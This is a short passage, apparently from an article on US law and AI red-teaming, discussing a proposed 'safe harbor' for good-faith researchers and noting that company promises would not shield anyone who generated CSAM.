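Such a test would be legally safer for the researcher if Congress created an exemption. As of November 2026, the US had no counterpart to Britain's testing defence. Mai and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal for a "safe harbor" for researchers who evaluate and red-team AI systems in good faith. Companies could voluntarily adopt part of the proposal by promising not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. That would help people who study over-refusal, political blocking or violent images, but it would not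 protect anyone who generated CSAM, because a company's promise does not bind prosecutors.
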